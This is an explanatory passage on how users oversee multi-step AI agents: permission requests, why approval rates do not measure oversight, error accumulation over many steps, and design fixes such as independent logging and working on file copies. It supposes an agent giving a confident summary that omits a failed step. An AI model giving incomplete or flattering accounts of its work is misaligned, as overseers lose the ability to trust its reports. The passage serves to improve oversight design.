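AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make the reviewer's job harder. An agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or sends a message. Users can easily approve actions they don't understand. To judge one properly, they may need to know what the agent found in earlier steps and what it will do next.

The share of requests that users approve doesn't show how well they oversee the agent. Suppose an agent asks permission for 100 actions, of which five are harmful, and two users each approve 95. If one refuses the five harmful actions and the other refuses five at random, the second stops an average of only 0.25 harmful actions. Even a user who approves all 100 may be acting sensibly if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. To measure overreliance, a company would have to know which actions were wrong,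 and the simplest way to know is again to plant a few wrong ones.

Checking only the finished work has a different drawback. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. The user then has to find the mistake in a long record or rely on the agent's summary, which may leave something out.

Scepticism does little to help users notice omissions. Users can check a sentence they doubt, but when they read a confident summary of sales in 12 regions, they may not know that the agent couldn't open the file for one of them.

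Designers can have ordinary software record which files the agent opened and which steps failed, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own report. If the agent works on a copy of the user's files, the user can undo most mistakes, so the agent needs to ask permission only for actions such as payments and emails. A user who receives two requests a day is more likely to read them than one who receives 40.
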